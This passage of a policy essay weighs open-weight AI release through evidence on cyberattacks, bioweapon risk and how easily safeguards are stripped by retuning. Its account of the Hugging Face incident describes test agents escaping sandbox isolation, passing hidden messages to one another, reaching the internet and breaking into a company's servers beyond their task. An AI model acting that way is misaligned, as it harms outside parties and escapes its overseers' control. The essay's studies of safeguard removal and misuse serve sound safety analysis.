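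The range was easier to attack than a well-defended company. Its computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one important set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

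AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the test better represents what people could do with an equally skilled open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests than what the public could do with a hosted model. Both successful models are hosted. Open models trailed the leading models in hacking skill by six to ten months in 2025, though AISI has since found a narrower gap.

These tests show that the cost of attack is falling fast. If other networks were as easy to enter as this one, attacking a thousand of them would cost about $168,000 at the median price. But the tests do not measure the offence-defence balance, because no defender had the same model. To measure it, AISI would have to let one copy of a model repair and guard a network while another tried to break in.

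### AI in defence

Evidence about defence comes mostly from searches for flaws. When AISI used several leading models to test the security of its own cloud systems, each model found something worth patching. Intertek (2026), a testing company, describes a government exercise in which teams spent a month using such models to scan the code of nine public organisations, but did not simulate attacks on the networks. Such exercises are useful because, as DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) acknowledges, tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform outside them.

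After finding a flaw, defenders must check that it is real, write a patch that does not break anything else, and install it on every affected machine. A model can speed up the first two jobs, but a hospital may still have to wait to install the patch until it can safely switch a device off. An attacker needs only one method that works, and can try again after a failed attempt. If models help both sides equally to find flaws, defenders could therefore be worse off for some time.

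Real attacks suggest that many organisations still lack basic security. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Most incidents at large organisations began in familiar ways, such as phishing, misuse of a genuine account or a flaw in software exposed to the internet. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames years of neglected maintenance, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) criticises "tech on the cheap". In energy and other critical industries, some old systems were never meant to be connected to the internet.

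Attacks seem to have increased since then. In early December the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there had been more attacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Neither account identifies the models involved, so the attacks are not evidence that open weights caused the increase. A count of attacks also doesn't show how many more there would have been, or how much worse they would have been, if defenders had not had AI too.

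### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability. Each agent worked on a separate task from a test called ExploitGym, in an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks.

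The agents got round this isolation through a shared store of software packages. They left messages for one another in it and used its flaws to reach the internet. Agents had started doing this in training runs in May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour, but the people who dealt with an outage of the store in July did not know how significant the behaviour was. They rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

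Agents that were stuck on their tasks then searched other companies' services for solutions. On 10 July one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed on the internet. Over the next two days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and gained administrator-level control of several groups of machines. Most agents already had the correct answers but kept going because they had read that the test also checked how an answer had been found. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

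Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly by using a language model to pick out important signals among its routine security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers with leading hosted models. The developers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days and sent neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials outside the company.

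The known damage was small for such a deep intrusion. The agents took some private data, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests, according to an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the agents' actions failed. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's later report told Forlini that the agent only simulated the results of the destructive commands it issued to the cloud service. Someone who wanted to do harm would not have taken that precaution.

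Supporters of open weights argue that the incident shows why defenders need models they control. In an opinion article for CEPA, a policy research centre, the consultant Brian Williamson concludes that AI defence matches AI offence if safeguards do not get in the way. He writes that the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, succeeded in "defusing the danger", but Hugging Face credits it only with analysing the attack, not with stopping it. The attackers had already moved through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

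Hugging Face benefited from having an open model, and keeping sensitive evidence in-house would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had not refused its requests. GLM-5.2 was already public, so a restriction only on more capable models would have left it available, unlike a ban on all open weights. Developers of hosted models could give verified investigators accounts with fewer refusals, but the investigators would still have to send their evidence to another company.

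Restricting publication would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had never published the weights of the models that carried it out. Nor did anyone order the agents to attack Hugging Face. The incident is therefore poor evidence about whether attackers or defenders gain more from open release, but it is better evidence of what a capable model with reduced safeguards can do to a real company with its own security staff, which AISI's simulations could not show. OpenAI expects open models to reach similar abilities soon. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public services would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but an open model run privately would not have those safeguards.

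The incident also shows that attacks can be hard to trace. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it could not tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open one. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had records that could settle the matter, but no developer has such records for a downloaded model. Outsiders have checked only part of what happened, because OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

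### Weighing the two sides

An attacker needs only one flaw to get into a system, so a defender has to protect every way in. But a serious attack usually takes many more steps after that, and a defender who notices any of them may be able to stop it. If an attack has 32 steps, as in "The Last Ones", and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that someone acts on in time, the attacker has a 19% chance of finishing. With a 1% chance of such an alarm per step, that rises to 72%. Good monitoring therefore makes a large difference, but only if defenders respond as fast as the attack moves. After the July break-in, Hugging Face changed its system so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

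Familiar precautions still help against AI attackers. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis for security staff, found that the July attack used known techniques with new speed and autonomy. It recommends isolating any system that runs untrusted code and monitoring how accounts and credentials are used. An organisation that already does this well has less to fear from a stronger model than one that has neglected it for years.

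Defenders also have the advantage of knowing their own systems. They can search source code that outsiders cannot see, and fix a program before they release it. Attackers can read open-source code too, but its maintainers can test changes before the public uses them. If developers of new models give defenders access first, defenders also get the head start that mattered in the example with ten flaws. But access to the model does little for an organisation without people to run it and install the repairs.

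The law, by contrast, restricts defenders. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), otto.barten and Martin consider a world in which many actors have AI powerful enough to attempt a takeover. They point out that a private security company can do little outside its clients' systems, police must stay within their territory, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. An attacker can ignore such limits and can also steal money or computing power. Defenders, however, have lawful resources, including public trust and help from the authorities. Barten and Martin rate computer security as moderately favourable to offence and biology as strongly so, but call these ratings speculative. They also used AI to help write the post.

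They add what they call the "single domain theorem", which says that attackers attempting a takeover may need to win in only one domain. Computer security would be such a domain if hacking alone could do enough damage, for instance by disabling power and communications across a country for months. Neither a simulated theft of administrator access nor the break-in at Hugging Face comes close to showing that it could.

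Restricting open release may affect the most capable attackers least. ITPro reports that the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. China can train its own models, and other states may be able to steal strong ones or buy access to them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, such attackers lie above the Goldilocks zone. Open weights would give more help to criminal gangs and small groups, which are harder to deter but may find it harder to turn a break-in into lasting damage.

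The computer-security case for restricting release is strongest while attackers have better tools and defenders have not yet repaired their systems. The length of that period will vary greatly. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to take old systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them. When AI companies and American officials warned in December that advances in AI threatened widely used encryption, stronger encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Even so, LBC reports that the NCSC's target for organisations to finish switching to it is January 2031. Delaying a model's release by a few months could protect a company that updates its software every week, but it would do little for one that needs four years to replace its encryption.

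## Offence and defence in biology

A software maker can quickly send the same fix to every user, but protecting people against a biological attack takes much longer. Supporters of a restriction therefore see biology as the clearest case in which attackers gain more than defenders, and Amodei cited it when he disputed that open models strengthen defence. There is good evidence that biological defence is slow, but weaker evidence that language models make attacks much easier, and that evidence depends on how skilled the attacker already is.

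### Why defence is slow

People share most of their biological weaknesses and cannot quickly change them. Before a vaccine can protect a population, scientists have to develop and test it, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to millions of people. The first Covid-19 vaccines came exceptionally fast, but they still reached the public about eleven months after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage because a pathogen multiplies by itself while defenders are still working on a remedy, and they add that many viruses still have no cure.

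The point about multiplying applies fully only to agents that spread from person to person. Anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin generally don't, so an attacker has to expose the victims directly. Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten that most classic bioterrorism agents "don't scale" for this reason. A contagious pathogen could kill far more people, but it could also reach the attacker's own country and supporters. That risk should deter most governments and many groups, though not someone who wants to kill indiscriminately.

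It may also be unclear whether an attack has taken place. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus with no licensed treatment. Because the virus circulates naturally, investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak. A government cannot credibly threaten to retaliate if it is unable to tell whether it was attacked.

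### What favours the defence

An attacker needs materials, equipment and skill in handling living cells, which people learn mainly by practice. Many projects also require synthetic DNA, and the companies that sell it can check orders for dangerous sequences. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which recommends strengthening this screening, presents a set of tests for AI agents, including one that measures whether a model can help a customer get past the checks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found that the model outperformed the median human expert on the benchmark, although it wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at the screening-evasion task. Capable models could therefore weaken one of the main barriers to an attack unless suppliers' screening improves as fast as the models do.

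Other defences work against many agents at once. Ventilation and masks reduce the spread of airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified, and routine testing of patients or sewage can reveal an outbreak early. None of these measures has to be perfect. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others, and three independent measures each cut transmission by 30%. The table shows how many new infections 100 initial cases would cause in the twelfth round of transmission, about two months later if each round takes five days.

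| Measures in use | People infected by each case | New infections in the twelfth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 6,000,000 |
| One | 1.75 | 82,500 |
| Two | 1.23 | 1,100 |
| Three | 0.86 | 16 |

With two measures, the outbreak still grows, but slowly enough to give vaccine developers time. The example leaves out immunity and assumes that everyone uses the measures from the first day. In practice, governments would need to stockpile masks and improve the air in buildings years in advance. If the pathogen spread twice as easily, even all three measures would not stop the growth.

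AI can speed up part of the defence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers used protein language models, which learn from the sequences of proteins, to predict how the Covid-19 virus might escape immunity and to accelerate work on vaccines and treatments. But most of this work takes place in laboratories, drug companies and health agencies, and developers could give those institutions access to a hosted model. A member of the public can't use a downloaded model to make and test a vaccine. Universal access therefore probably adds less to defence in biology than in computer security, where a small business can use a downloaded model to check its own software. Open models would still benefit scientists whom hosted services exclude or whose harmless questions the filters block.

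### Beginners in the laboratory

How much attackers gain is harder to establish, because no ethical experiment can have people make a weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a harmless substitute in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

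Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily account for the difference. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. It also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

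Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in a Bayesian analysis and estimated that language models made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial was too small to narrow this down, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core sequence. With the actual completion rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

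Beginners seem to have had trouble getting reliable help from the models, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals. The people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on written tests, which involve no lab work. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This suggests that a lack of practical skill limits beginners more than a lack of knowledge does.

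The trial may overstate or understate the danger. An attacker would have to obtain the working laboratory and materials that the organisers supplied, but could spend more than eight weeks on the work and use a newer model. The participants used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the much stronger models of 2026. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges), so the trial is a reasonable guide to how much open models of equal ability could help an attacker. If open models trail the best hosted ones by about six months, as Alexander estimates, models this capable were probably available for download by early 2026.

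The trial also did not measure whether AI would lead more people to attempt an attack. A 40% increase in each attempt's chance of success would raise the expected number of successful attacks as much as a 40% increase in the number of attempts. Even a modest benefit to each beginner could matter if a free model also led many more people to think they could carry out an attack.

### Skilled users

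People with training may gain more from a model than beginners do, because they can spot wrong answers and already know how to work in a laboratory. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a trial with 33 participants in which biologists with doctorates planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those who used a model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. The trial measured only planning, and nobody appears to have tested how much AI helps experts carry out such work in a laboratory.

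SecureBio also concluded that GPT-5.5's ability to help experts plan remains a critical concern. On a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virology, the model scored 52%, better than every human expert who had taken it. Three scientists also questioned the model for about 22 hours, and in one conversation it proposed a series of experiments that closely matched a study not yet published. They found that it usually withheld practical details, which probably limits its value to beginners, but that experienced people could still use its advice on research directions and likely obstacles.

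Developers try to judge when such help becomes dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic, tests of its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company can no longer rule out such help from its current models. Although it has not shown that the danger exists, it has tightened its safeguards as a precaution and restricts a wide range of biological questions on Claude Fable 5. A separate Anthropic risk report treats the production of known chemical and biological weapons as a distinct threat. The protections it lists include real-time filters, monitoring and access controls, all of which depend on the model being hosted.

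### Tests of open-weight models

Evidence about the open models is thinner. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a new open model, with twelve others, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Glimmer, on tests of virology, molecular biology and human pathogens. Beam's developer rated the model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", and reports that outside evaluations, where applicable, supported its ratings. The knowledge tests allowed only one reply to each question, without tools, so they are weak evidence of how much a model might help someone over months of work. The comparison also measures only the risk that Beam adds to that of existing open models, so it cannot rule out that all thirteen are dangerous.

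Governments have looked more closely at hacking than at biology. When the British and American AI testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its weights were due for release, they concentrated on its computer security abilities (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). An open model's refusals can be weak: CBS News reports that researchers at Mindgard, a private company, talked an earlier model, Kimi 2.6, into offering a detailed plan for an attack with engineered pathogens. This doesn't prove that the plan would work, since language models often give wrong answers confidently.

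Specialised biology models may matter as much as chatbots, and their developers typically publish the weights. Some developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of training, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) shows that further training can restore almost all of the ability lost by doing so. Such training used to require experience in computational biology, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI coding assistants now make it easier for people without that background.

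### Misuse of a hosted model

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Such evidence about real users is rare. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. All five cases involved research that could also lead to vaccines or medicines, and several had links to state programmes.

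In one case, a service that resold access to AI models helped virologists get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. The virologists wanted help with a grant application for research at a military institute that would make chikungunya spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, but the service later began sending such requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that these models mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.

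Stronger models helped in other cases. A customer of a different reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins. Anthropic's filter largely did not interfere with them because the company had designed it to keep beginners from making known weapons of mass harm. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity by institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

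Anthropic says that the cases do not show an imminent threat. They do show that state-linked scientists want leading American models enough to hide their identity and location. Outsiders cannot verify the details, because Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. Anthropic also sells hosted models, so it benefits if people believe that hosting makes models safer. Even so, no developer could have investigated the users of a downloaded model in this way.

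Google reported a more openly malicious request in the same week. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) describes a person who asked Google's Gemini model for full instructions on making weaponised biological agents. Anthropic sees such openness as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, since skilled people can present dangerous work as ordinary research.

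### Terrorists or states

People who fear biological attacks disagree about who would carry them out. The record of terrorists is reassuring. Alexander points out that among the attacks by non-state groups in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, the median death toll is zero, and the list omits plotters whom the police caught in time. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts how the Rajneeshee cult put salmonella in the salad bars of ten restaurants in Oregon in 1984. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo tried anthrax and botulinum toxin before its sarin attack in Tokyo, but both failed.

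However, the median would still be zero if one attack on the list had killed a million people, so it does not measure the worst case. Not all the attackers were amateurs, either. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He would not have needed AI, but the case shows that a skilled person with access to a laboratory can also have a motive to kill.

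Others think terrorism gets too much attention, and worry more that a state such as North Korea could gain the ability to kill billions of people. A state can pay scientists, build secure laboratories, keep trying after failures and hide the purpose of the work from its own staff. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. However, the threat of retaliation deters states more than it deters terrorists, and a government might want a biological weapon mainly as a deterrent. Even then, an accident or a miscalculation could cause a disaster.

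If lone terrorists are the main danger, restricting open release would target people who have few other ways to get a capable, unmonitored model. The restriction would matter most once models could make up for a beginner's lack of laboratory skill, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models could not. But beginners may not be the first to succeed, which weakens the case for waiting until a first small attack before acting. A trained biologist acting alone, or a small group that recruits one, already has the practical skill and could use a model for planning and analysis. Losing private access to a strong model could be a real obstacle for such people, and they are far fewer than the people who can download a file.

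Restricting open release does less against states because, as with hacking, they have other routes to a capable model. They can use resellers, as in Anthropic's cases, and can also train their own specialists. A poor state with few experts would lose more from a restriction than Russia or China, since it could not easily train a strong model itself and would risk exposure each time it used a hosted one. Even so, a government willing to spend years on a biological weapon could probably accept a weaker model or a delay of several months. Against such a government, retaliation, inspections and defences that work against many pathogens would matter more than whether developers publish their weights.

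## Tunability, or who can change what a model will do

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Much of the danger in hacking and biology depends on whether a model keeps refusing once its weights are public. The argument's third premise is that it won't keep refusing, because anyone can retune open weights. A person who retunes a model may want to remove its refusals, add skills it lacks, or replace its goals and loyalties. Removing refusals is cheap and reduces the model's ability only slightly. Adding skills is more expensive, and OpenAI achieved less when it tried this on one of its own models. Researchers have barely measured how hard it is to replace a model's goals, but the limited evidence suggests that it is more like removing refusals than adding skills.

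### Removing refusals

A model picks up most of its knowledge in its main training and learns to refuse requests afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that this later training rarely erases what the model knows. Someone who removes the refusals therefore doesn't have to teach the model the answers.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification. Other researchers had hardened five of the models against tampering. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least one modification produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while reducing the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

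That limit on lost ability keeps the result realistic. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%, and a model that weak may agree to any request but be little help with it. The grader also judged whether answers were convincing, not whether they would work. The scores therefore show that the models had largely stopped refusing, but not that they were dangerous, and the largest had only about 8 billion parameters. Larger models seem no harder to alter. In preliminary tests, one with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86 and one with 70 billion scored 0.93, both higher than smaller models from the same families after the same changes.

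Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues tested seven of them on three models. Four made almost no difference on the two models that already had safety training. Two others cut the Llama models' general test scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the models still gave harmful answers. The seventh, TAR, lowered one model's average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, and one of them, after careful adjustment, cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07.

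Such defences may therefore help against half-hearted attempts and accidents. Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it to a harmless task, and that standard tests often miss the change. The defences are less promising against a determined attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove.

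For now, removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes little expertise or money, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel. They report that people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

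### Adding skills

Making a model do something it cannot yet do is harder. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training tools.

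Training the model not to refuse unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. The researchers also made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking. Biology scores rose on many tests. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. The model stayed below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training for that task.

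Training on 264 hacking exercises improved the model little. It did slightly better on professional-level problems, but the difference could have been chance, and without hints it never succeeded in a simulated network. It had not refused hacking tasks before this training, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on good ideas too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these general skills, and more hacking practice did not improve them much.

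Overall, the retrained versions remained below o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this training did not bring gpt-oss to the "High" level of danger, which in biology means that a model can give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI judged that the release would add little risk and published the weights.

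OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so its comparison underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. Petropoulos and colleagues object that the standard shifts as other models improve, and that OpenAI made the decision without outside oversight, although SecureBio helped run some of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability and presented no comparable tests.

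The result also dates from 2025. Since then, leading hosted models have completed simulated attacks far harder than the ones gpt-oss failed. Once an open model has similar skills, an attacker will only need to remove its refusals. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger models. The difficulty of adding skills is therefore likely to offer less protection with each generation of open models.

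### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with the same design but different data. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the main collection. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but much worse on biology questions that could be relevant to weapons.

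The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by retraining them on 24,453 documents about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models substantially resisted this training, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

Each attempt at this attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost $136 at $4 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect data to be a larger obstacle than computing power. The documents came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this relatively harmless substitute. A beginner might not know what to collect, but a state laboratory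 would and might already have the data.

Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing facts. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Another defence, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it without a model. The risk is greater if a model can combine many passages into a plan that the person could not have made.

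Careful filtering seems to work better than partial filtering. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data in gpt-oss's training, and the model did about as well in biology as one trained on all of it. By contrast, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. In their largest models, this set back the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. But the result covers only what the models learned in their original training, and teaching them medicine later might take far less computing power.

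Hacking is a harder case for filtering. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous skills, such as offensive hacking, that are closely tied to useful ones, such as defensive hacking. A model that has never learned to recognise flaws in programs cannot repair them. Filtering is more promising in biology, where open access adds less to defence, although it would also make open models less useful to some scientists.

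### Replacing goals and loyalties

A model without refusals does what its user asks. Replacing a model's goals goes further, because goals guide what it does when it has no exact instructions. For example, someone might retune a model that negotiates for customers so that it secretly favours a supplier, or retune one that weighs the interests of everyone affected so that it serves only its owner.

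Most of the evidence on how hard it is to protect a model's goals from change comes from related questions. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish a model's knowledge from its propensities, such as its readiness to comply with harmful requests or its adherence to a set of principles. Precise facts come from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove them. Other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, but the resulting models did not reliably resist misuse. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that this is because propensities do not depend on precise facts. If they are right, developers cannot protect a model's goals by filtering its training data, because any model trained on a wide range of text has learned about fraud, obedience and betrayal.

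At least one publicly available model has had its political outlook changed. The American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Wallace and colleagues list the resulting model, R1-1776, among the "uncensored" models available for download. But changing a model's answers on certain topics is easier than giving it a new purpose that it will pursue reliably through weeks of unsupervised work. None of these studies measured what giving it such a purpose would cost or how much ability the model would lose.

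### Competition and the law-abiding majority

Some accounts of a stable future, such as Zuckerberg's picture of AI agents that keep one another in check, assume that most AI systems will obey the law. If a model obeys the law only because its developer trained it to, anyone who has the weights can decide whether it keeps doing so.

Competition may encourage model holders to choose dishonest agents over honest ones. Suppose two companies use AI agents to negotiate with their customers. If both use honest agents, each company earns 3. If one company retunes its agents to lie, it earns 4 and its rival earns 1. If both companies' agents lie, customers trust neither company and each earns 2. Lying pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies end up with 2 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

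Even a small advantage in growth can add up. Suppose retuned agents control 1% of the resources that AI agents manage, and law-abiding agents control the rest. If the law-abiding agents' resources grow by 20% a year and the retuned agents' by 30%, the two groups will be equal after about 57 years. If the rates are 50% and 100%, this takes only about 16 years. The authorities can reverse the trend by confiscating enough of the retuned agents' resources each year: more than about 8% in the slower case, and more than 25% in the faster one. The law-abiding majority can therefore stay in control, but only if it can find the retuned agents, and open weights make them harder to find.

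Companies already face such temptations, and many resist them because they fear the courts or expect to deal with the same customers again. Those restraints would still apply to companies that use AI, but they are weakest when a single move could decide the contest, because the victim may be unable to punish the cheat afterwards. Employers who want to break the law are also restrained today by the need to find people willing to help, any of whom may report them. A retuned model is much less likely to object, and the employer can run thousands of copies of it.

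This argument rests on incentives, not observed behaviour. Nobody seems to have reliably measured how often businesses or governments have retuned models to break the law. Many people who remove refusals may only want a model that stops rejecting reasonable requests.

### Who can retune a model

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups by skill and resources. The last column of the table combines their description with the test results above.

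| Group | Skills and resources | Changes within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Ready-made tools | None to the weights, but they can download a version that others have altered |
| Skilled developers | One server and publicly available software | Removing refusals from models that fit on their hardware |
| Professional teams | Engineers who can fully retrain a model and build AI agents | Removing refusals from larger models and adapting them to specialised work |
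| Well-resourced actors | Staff, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's | Adding skills, as far as further training allows |

OpenAI's imagined attacker belongs in the last group, and even that attacker could not make gpt-oss good at hacking. Few people could therefore add new skills to open weights, but the premise that "anyone" can retune them largely holds for refusals, because one team can remove those and share the altered model with everyone who can run it.

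New skills can spread in the same way, but a group that has paid a million dollars to add them has more reason to keep them to itself. A state would not want its enemies to have the improved model, and a gang might prefer to sell access. So open release probably spreads unrestricted models much more widely than specially trained ones.

### Hosted models and honest retuning

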